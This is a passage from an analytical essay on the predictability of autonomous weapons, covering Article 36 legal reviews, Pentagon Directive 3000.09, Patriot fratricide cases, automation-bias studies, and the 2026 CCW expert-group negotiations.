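The objection is strongest when the weapon stays the same but the conditions of its use change. If the enemy starts covering its tanks with foliage and civilians start driving tracked vehicles, the trial evidence becomes less useful, but it is hard to call the munition a new weapon. Other rules still require the state to avoid unlawful attacks, so it needs to notice the change whatever Article 36 requires. The argument about the article therefore matters mainly for whether other states can complain that a country failed to conduct a review, and less for what a careful army should do.

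For a frozen model, the reviewer can write the triggers for a new review into the original approval. These might be a new type of target, a new region, or any retrained version that attacks a recorded civilian vehicle that the old version did not attack. The last trigger is easy to check with recordings from earlier trials. It might require a review of an update that is better overall, but a lawyer should probably see why the munition now attacks something it previously did not.

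If a munition learns during use, there is no obvious point at which to review it again. The reviewer would have to approve a range of future behaviour in advance, and would need evidence that learning couldn't take the munition outside that range. Run-time assurance could provide this evidence for the area and time limits but not for target recognition, so a reviewer would have good reason to prohibit learning in target recognition.

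Reviewers also need to know when a system has changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies carry this out, a contractor could no longer replace the munition's software in secret, but someone would still have to tell the reviewer and the commander about the change.

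### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Its best-known requirement is that autonomous weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Much of the directive also concerns predictability, although it uses other terms. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

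The directive does not define sufficient confidence. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the military's objectives. It has a senior official oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no thresholds itself. Reviewers can therefore hold a munition used in a town to a stricter standard than a gun used at sea, but an outsider can't use the directive to judge whether a particular weapon should have passed.

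Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military puts them into service. Before the second approval, the officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- commanders and operators have training that lets them understand what the weapon can and can't do
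- someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have completed a legal review

The requirement for fast reprogramming is sensible, but each correction may make earlier tests less relevant. The directive therefore requires appropriate testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The extent of the testing depends partly on the weapon's *operating states*, which for the munition might be searching, diving and disarmed. A new state, such as landing to wait, needs additional tests, and a change in how the weapon can move between states may require testers to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. Retraining the classifier doesn't necessarily add a state or change how the munition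 can move between states. But it can change which vehicles cause a dive, so testers who looked mainly for new states could underestimate the effect of retraining.

A modified weapon also needs a new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved weapon that it falls outside the original approval. Predictions of how a weapon will behave depend on much the same factors. Commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing. These rules tie approval to the tested conditions more explicitly than Article 36 does. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's general requirements for testing and legal review.

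Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied the original 2012 version and described two kinds of control. Direct control includes an operator's power to override the weapon, while indirect control is the trust that people can have in its performance. Under this definition, testing is a form of human control and predictability is part of control. The 2023 text separates control and predictability more. Before a weapon enters service, officials check whether commanders can exercise judgement over it and, separately, whether tests have assessed how it performs, so a weapon could pass either check and fail the other.

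### Weapons that skip the senior review

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals. One is a supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, among the more predictable uses of autonomy. Another is a *semi-autonomous* weapon, which attacks only particular targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover mines at all, although their effects are hard to foresee.

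The munition in the valley would need both approvals. Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group, but not a general class such as armoured vehicles. If the commander instead sent the munition after one column that a scout had just seen, it might count as semi-autonomous. This category includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, if they rely on procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on a forecast of what will be in view. If that forecast is poor, the munition may choose among vehicles nobody selected, without having had the senior review required for a weapon classified as autonomous.

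Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The article also notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because their users approve each target as a matter of policy. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its category without specific approval, but a change in procedure is much easier to overlook than a change in hardware.

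Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response that did not radically change the 2012 policy. The directive sets out a way to approve autonomous weapons and, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported, does not forbid them. Outsiders can't tell whether "sufficient confidence" is a demanding standard in practice without knowing how many weapons officials have rejected or sent back for more tests. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

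When NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared in June 2026, the Pentagon had not updated the directive since 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. A new version may have appeared since then, so the 2023 requirements reliably describe American policy only up to that summer.

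The memorandum defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not predictability. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the system's intended conditions. That is a sensible goal for engineers, but a legal reviewer should be wary of it, because the review is based on intended use and tests provide the least evidence about performance under other conditions.

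### Faster approvals and fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has also been trying to approve some weapons much faster. On 28 September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while others complete the paperwork. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the memo by 10 November, so some of these terms may have changed (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

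There is good reason to review these weapons quickly, since a base that waits six months for a perfect review may be attacked in the meantime. Many of the weapons are not autonomous, and those that are often have a fairly narrow task. The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so it need not shorten the tests. But it does limit how long a lawyer who doubts the evidence has to work out why, and it takes time to discover that an error rate was measured on the wrong kind of traffic.

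The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that this applies to the same system, configuration and use. The StormBreaker bomb's failures on a second aircraft illustrate why that restriction is important. With learned software, officials may also need to run the tests they might hope to skip in order to find out whether a change has created a new risk.

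Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to oversee standards for realistic tests, approve the test plans of major programmes and judge the results. In 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office cut to 30 civilian posts. Its duties under the directive have not changed, so it will have to examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely.

Other parts of the government are supposed to add some testing capacity. In its memorandum, the White House asked for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. A shared range could help reviewers compare weapons, but it would take time to build.

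Some testing may also move closer to the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 plan for a new military command devoted to autonomous systems. The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems is expected to handle development testing, and a task force for autonomous warfare is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill, not yet law in October 2026, would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests.

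Testers inside such a command would know the weapons well and could report problems to the engineers quickly. They would also work for an organisation whose success depends on getting autonomous weapons into service. If they reported 299 trials of the munition without a failure, a reviewer would want to know how many earlier versions had failed, and would need someone outside the command who could find out.

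## Can a human supervisor make up for an unpredictable system?

An operator might catch a weapon's mistakes even when the military can't predict them. An earlier calculation for the munition in the valley assumed that the operator would cancel 80% of mistaken dives. Real operators may do much worse, because they may have only seconds to act, and their main source of information is often the machine they are supposed to correct.

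### Twenty seconds

To correct an unexpected action, a supervisor has to notice it, understand what is going wrong, decide to intervene, and act in time. If she succeeds at each step 95% of the time, given that she succeeded at the earlier ones, she corrects 0.95^4, or about 81%, of unexpected actions.

Suppose the radar of a gun that defends a ship detects an object 5 km away, closing at 250 metres per second. The object will reach the ship in 20 seconds, but if the gun has to hit it at least 1 km away, only 16 seconds remain. Suppose also that the operator needs two seconds to notice the track, five to compare it with other information, three to decide and one to press a button. She can properly supervise one engagement, which takes her 11 seconds, but not two at once, which would take 22. If 20 objects arrive together, she has less than one second for each.

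If one of 20 engagements is a mistake and the supervisor doesn't know which, she has a 5% chance of picking it by checking one thoroughly and ignoring the rest. The software could flag the engagement with the lowest confidence score, but detectors for unfamiliar objects miss many of those objects.

### A Tornado with a dead transponder

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system had misclassified the aircraft, but a person had to approve each launch, so it wasn't acting as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Human approval should have made the mistakes easier to stop.

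The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

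The battery's crew noticed the track and had a minute to act, far longer than the ship's operator had, but nearly everything they knew about it came from the system that had misclassified it. They made one independent check, sending an identification signal to the Tornado, but the aircraft's transponder, which answers such signals, had a fault. The cause was probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew couldn't try a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. They could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

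The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the known threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

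Better foresight might have saved the aircraft without help from the crew. The criteria were fixed rules, so someone who compared them with the published approach to the base could have worked out that a descending aircraft without a working transponder might look like a missile. The inquiry noted that the Tornado might have flown a different route if the people who wrote the procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

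The inquiry made 12 recommendations. The published ones include research into transponder failures and closer coordination between the people who plan the use of airspace and those who run operations in it. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures.

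### Three sets of operators, one mistake

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the incident. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

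The summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. It found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The Post's account gives no total time for the decision, so it isn't clear whether the operators were short of time as well as badly informed.

Three groups of people could have caught this error, but each seems to have treated the others' reports as independent confirmation. An example with an invented error rate shows how misleading that can be. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and a battery's system recognises every missile but also mistakes one in 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile. The system then raises four false alarms for each real missile, so only one alarm in five is real. If a second battery raises the same alarm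 and its errors are independent of the first's, the track is almost certainly a missile. But if the second system makes the same errors as the first, the chance that the track is a missile is still only one in five.

The ratio of 4,000 to one comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Its task force, which examined both shootdowns, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Eight of those engagements were judged successful and the ninth a probable success. The task force estimated that possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. On that basis, two shootdowns might be a failure rate of around one in a million, which is too low for any realistic series of trials to have measured.

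The task force thought the Patriot's way of operating was poorly suited to these conditions. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to during a heavy missile attack. The task force recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to create safe corridors for returning aircraft, improve the links between air defence units, and repair the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

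The recommendations depend on each other. Even with more control, the Patriot crew might well have made the same decision if they had the same display and still got no response from the Tornado's transponder. More oversight also takes time. A crew facing nine missiles in a month usually has time for a second look, but during a barrage the delay might let a missile through. It would make sense to choose the degree of automation based on the expected traffic, which again requires somebody to forecast the conditions of use.

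### How readily do people follow a machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to an *error of commission*, in which someone follows bad advice, or an *error of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

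Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

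Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it.

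This is reasonable evidence that a little familiarity with AI makes people more willing to defer to it, though the differences are modest. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have averaged 2.5, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

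In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

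| | Cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a supervisor, because it gives the chance that someone follows bad advice. Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to do so, even after the analysis adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Military training may be the reason, but the study can't show this, because the cadets were all volunteers at one American academy and took part three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries.

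Kahn and colleagues count the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it. This measure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets completed 2,360 rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, and half of those, roughly 520, were easier rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

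The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. Militaries want operators to rely more on better-tested systems, but this helps only if the description of the testing is accurate. In the experiment, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be correct.

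Supervising an autonomous weapon is harder than this task in one important way. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they always had their own opinion to compare with it. A weapon's supervisor may have been watching uneventful video for hours, and the strike goes ahead if she does nothing. Her typical mistake would be an error of omission, which the experiment could not measure.

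Making a weapon more reliable may also make its supervisor less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, 5% of a munition's dives are mistakes, and its wary operator catches 80% of them, so 1% of dives end in a mistaken strike. Engineers then cut the munition's error rate to 2%, but the operator relaxes and catches only 40% of mistakes. Mistaken strikes rise from 1% to 1.2% of dives.

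### One airliner, two diagnoses

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, blames failures of cooperation between people and machines, and quotes an account that mentions overconfidence in the system's abilities. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

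These diagnoses suggest different remedies. Training a crew to question the machine more would help with overconfidence, but it could make matters worse if the machine was right and the crew didn't believe it. An army can't solve the problem simply by making its operators more sceptical or more trusting. Operators need to be able to predict when the system is likely to be wrong.

### Do explanations help?

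The system might give operators this knowledge by explaining its decisions. For example, a munition could highlight the parts of an image that led it to classify a vehicle as armour. If it highlights a harvester's tracks, the operator might realise the mistake before the munition strikes.

Wood, a philosopher, doubts that explanations of a weapon's decisions will help much in battle. He thinks they are valuable mainly to designers and to engineers who investigate faults, since both have time to study them. Many autonomous weapons use simple rules that need no special explanation. If a weapon runs without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation while it operates, and an advance list of everything that might influence its decisions would be too long to use.

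He objects that an explanation for the operator of a supervised weapon must be short enough to read in seconds, but a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters. He cites Cynthia Rudin's example of software that labelled the same picture of a dog as a Siberian husky and as a transverse flute. The highlighted areas that "explained" the two labels were almost identical. An operator who saw only the explanation for the husky label would not know that almost the same areas could equally well support an absurd one.

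Wood also worries that explanations will make militaries complacent. A military might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the weapon, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment. He would prefer *handlers*, who train with a particular system and learn how it behaves, as a soldier does with a combat dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog and predict what the dog will do next, but he doubts that a written description would enable a stranger to do the same.

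The analogy with a dog handler works best for a system that a crew uses often and recovers afterwards. A handler learns by seeing, hundreds of times, what her dog does and whether she predicted it. A crew can't gain that experience with a munition that explodes on its first mission, although they could practise with recordings or a reusable copy. Retraining a classifier may also suddenly change how it behaves. Familiarity helps least in new conditions, such as a munition's first use in snow, where understanding how the classifier works may be a better guide.

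Wood did not test his argument experimentally, but existing experiments give it some support. In *Managing Expectations*, Mohan (2022) reports that evaluations of DARPA's explainable AI research programme found that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder users' performance. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people check the machine's output for themselves seem to work better.

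None of this settles whether explanations make operators better at predicting a weapon or only more confident, because performance and trust are different from prediction. To test this directly, researchers could show operators new scenes, ask them for the probability that the munition will dive, and score their forecasts with and without explanations. Suppose that without explanations they are 70% confident in each forecast and right 70% of the time. Their average Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. With explanations, they are right 72% of the time but feel 90% confident, and their score worsens to about 0.23. Counting only correct answers would make the explanations look helpful, even though the operators' probabilities had become less accurate.

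### When can supervision take the place of prediction?

Supervision can make up for unpredictability when the operator can recognise a mistake independently and still has time to stop it. The munition's video link is promising because a person can often tell a harvester from a tank at a glance, using the same image that the classifier misclassified. She doesn't need to know in advance which vehicles it will get wrong. The Patriot crews mostly saw symbols that the software had already interpreted, so they had much less information for spotting its mistakes.

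Even with good video, the timing is tight. Suppose a dive lasts eight seconds at 30 metres per second, and the munition needs the last 60 metres to pull out. An abort command must then arrive within six seconds. An operator who needs five seconds can just manage this over a link with a one-second delay. Engineers could give her more time by making the munition circle over its chosen target for 20 seconds before diving. Some tanks might escape, but the Tornado case supports circling first, since the Patriot would probably have corrected its mistake after a short wait. The cadets' results are also encouraging, because they usually resisted wrong advice when they could check it, even with only seconds to look at each aircraft.

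Someone who isn't operating the system can sometimes intervene. The AI Incident Database reproduces a reporter's account of a Patriot command post in 2003, where operators were watching their screens intently when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Patriots were showing incoming missiles where there were friendly aircraft, and sometimes where there was nothing. The warning was useful because the technician apparently knew something the screens did not show. Relying on such a person being nearby would be risky.

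Supervision depends on prediction when an operator has more weapons than she can watch at once. Suppose she supervises 20 munitions but can watch only four at a time. If all 20 are equally likely to dive by mistake, there is a 20% chance that she is watching the one that does. But if testers have found that 90% of mistakes happen over farmland, and only four munitions are over farmland, she can watch those four and have a chance to stop nine in ten mistakes. The same test results would also help her decide whether to launch at all.

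Supervision adds almost nothing when the communications link is down, when one operator has 20 seconds to oversee 20 engagements, or when the operator has no information beyond the output she is supposed to check. Predictability doesn't help her during such an attack either, because even if she knows that one engagement in a hundred goes wrong, she can't tell which one or stop it. That knowledge is useful before launch, when she can still reduce the number of weapons, restrict where they fly, or refuse to launch them.

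An army that relies on supervision therefore has to test its operators as well as its weapons. It could stage mistaken dives in exercises and count how many the operators stop. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, if they stopped all of 14 staged mistakes, the army could claim with 95% confidence that they catch more than 80% of them. To claim with the same confidence that they catch more than 95%, it would need 59 staged mistakes without a miss. The mistakes should also be about as rare as in real use, since people who expect one every few minutes will be unusually alert. If one dive in a hundred is a mistake, the operators would have to watch about 5,900 dives to encounter 59 mistakes.

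## Should international rules require predictability?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest. The second ban would apply even to weapons whose effects were perfectly predictable. The ICRC repeated all three proposals in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

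The ICRC's first ban can apply to a weapon's design or to a particular use of it. If the munition in the valley kept retraining its classifier on its own outputs, the ban might rule it out everywhere. If the classifier were frozen and had been tested thoroughly over open country, a commander could still launch the munition there, but perhaps not into a town at night. The ban's scope depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

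### From the ICRC's ban to a diplomatic draft

States have mostly discussed the idea under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "elements" of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block text it opposes.

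*Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 draft by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains a version of the ICRC's ban. It would prohibit using such a weapon if, in the circumstances of an attack, its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). The draft doesn't use the word "predictable", but a weapon whose effects can be anticipated is predictable. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, so "anticipated" is the more important addition.

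This version is narrower than the ICRC's. It covers use but not design, so a state could build a munition with an erratic classifier and break this rule only if it launched it. It also does not require anyone to explain the weapon's effects. Tying the standard to existing law makes the ban easier to accept, but a state that thinks the law requires little foresight can interpret the ban the same way.

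Under other paragraphs, the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. States should also make sure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. This may leave a gap if the munition is ordered to attack armoured vehicles and learns in flight to classify harvesters as armour. Its orders haven't changed, so a state could argue that its mission parameters haven't either.

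### The dispute over paragraph 40(c)

By September 2026 the draft also named predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in paragraph 40(c). The paragraph was in a list of things that states "should" do, so it would only have encouraged them to act. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from that March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a binding instrument and for the group to stop describing this part of the text as additional to states' legal obligations.

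On 2 and 3 September, delegates argued about the paragraph. The United Nations (2026) publishes unofficial transcripts of the sessions, generated by speech-recognition software. The software often omits subparagraph letters, and it seems to have turned "Stop Killer Robots" into "Slovakia, Robert" at one point. The general positions are clear enough, but individual words may be wrong.

On the first afternoon, several states asked for a qualifier. Australia suggested "adequately". Singapore wanted the chair to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", because the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the paragraph set. Singapore and Japan both attributed a similar proposal to France. The UK wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable", and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning.

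If a rule required weapons to be "traceable" without defining the word, it could be read as a rule about keeping logs or as a different rule about who answers for an attack. The UK took the term to mean that engineers can reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, and said that it was generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. The next day, Pakistan defended the term by arguing that accountability would be impossible without it. The two views are compatible, since a log of what a munition's camera recorded could help investigators find out who was at fault.

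The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that session, he said he had removed an earlier paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations had objected to "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. The deletion renumbered 40(c) as 39(c). The new 39(c) had "adequately" before "reliable" but no qualifier on "predictable", and it no longer mentioned explainability.

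That afternoon, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems. It argued that the sentence, read literally, demanded a guarantee that nobody could give for any complex system, including human operators. The United States preferred to delete 39(c) but was willing to work on the concepts if others accepted that this would take much more drafting. Israel supported deletion because the standards set by the terms and their relation to the law were unclear. Its main concern was the term "traceable".

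Switzerland asked in reply how a state could comply with the law if it couldn't predict a weapon's effects, for example when assessing collateral damage. Pakistan said that it did not seek absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier, but that a system had to be predictable for people to anticipate its effects. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the paragraph in some form. Six more speakers were waiting and no solution was in sight, so the chair moved on.

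Switzerland's question is hard to answer if "predict" means foreseeing effects, but it doesn't follow that a commander must predict everything the weapon does.

### Four qualifiers that mean different things

Nobody in the recorded exchange defended absolute predictability, so a qualifier was enough to meet Türkiye's main objection. Türkiye offered four: "adequately", "reasonably", "sufficiently" and "to the extent feasible". The last differs from the others because it requires only as much predictability as is achievable, even if that is too little for the decision at hand. Suppose a commander planning an attack in a town needs to know which street a munition will strike, so that she can judge who will be nearby, but the best possible forecast identifies only the district. She could not use the munition there under a rule requiring "sufficiently" predictable effects, but she could under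 a rule requiring effects to be predictable "to the extent feasible", because nobody could have made a better forecast.

Sri Lanka made much the same complaint about the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on human control, fearing they would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

"Sufficiently" is the better qualifier, but only if the text specifies what the predictability has to be sufficient for. Australia and the United States suggested similar answers. Australia said that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with the law. The United States wanted paragraph 39 and the two after it to state that their purpose was compliance with humanitarian law. Combined, they would give something like "sufficiently predictable for the people responsible to judge whether an attack is lawful". Pakistan, Ireland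 and Switzerland were open to a closer link with compliance, though Switzerland added that a "should" paragraph could also serve purposes beyond the law. The delegations seem to have been closer to agreement on this paragraph than the calls for deletion suggest.

### Does the text need the word "predictable"?

On 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) suggested a way around the dispute in a joint statement. They accepted that no treaty on the law of armed conflict lists predictability as a separate requirement, but called it an implicit operational necessity because the rules on precautions and proportionality presume that people can foresee the effects of an attack. They also agreed that the four terms lacked settled meanings, so they thought it would be more useful to write the substance of each term into the relevant parts of the text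 than to list the terms in one subparagraph.

In their reading, much of the substance was already there. The table uses the paragraph numbers of 2 September and adds an example for the munition in the valley.

| Term | Where Utrecht and APILS found it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Ban on use when nobody can anticipate the effects (32) | The commander doesn't launch into a town if she can't foresee whom the strike will harm |
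| Reliability | Stable performance (38c), testing (40a), bias in data (41) | Testers fly the munition over real farmland, and developers train it on harvesters |
| Explainability | Understanding of expected use and effects (40), and of capabilities and limitations (45) | The manual warns that the classifier confuses harvesters with tanks |
| Traceability | Investigation of incidents (47), plus a proposed sentence on keeping logs | The army keeps a recording of what the camera saw before each dive |

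This is a good solution in principle, because a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate would do more than a recommendation that systems be predictable, and it addresses the effects a commander has to judge. But the substance then depends on paragraphs that were also in dispute. The United States had technical concerns about paragraph 32 and planned significant edits to it. It also said it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing modified weapons.

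"Understood" is also a poor substitute for "predicted", as landmines show. On 3 September, the chair weakened the word further by changing the text so that states need only ensure that something *can* be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. A developer could arguably meet that standard by explaining the problem with harvesters in a long technical file that no commander reads.

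### What did the experts adopt?

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, probably because the chair had announced that he would "stop the clock". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text but that it was not yet public.

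According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as those to design and development, the stages at which developers do much of the work on predictability. The chair's own summary is consistent with this account. He mentioned none of the four terms when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later, and described risk-reduction measures that rest on one requirement, that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances (United Nations transcript).

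If the final text is as the chair described it, that requirement covers whether people can understand a forecast, but not whether the forecast is accurate. A commander may expect the munition to strike only tanks, understand exactly what this would mean for the people in the valley, and still be wrong about what it will strike.

It is less clear whether the final report kept the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Human Rights Watch says the report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, but this could refer to a different paragraph, on weapons that are incapable of lawful use. In a statement a few hours before adoption, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that contained the word "must". The ban had been paragraph 32 two days earlier, so it may still have been there. But the paragraph on legal reviews had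 meanwhile moved from 38 to 37, so the group had probably deleted or merged at least one earlier paragraph, and the new 32 may not be the old one. Settling the question would require the exact wording of the final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

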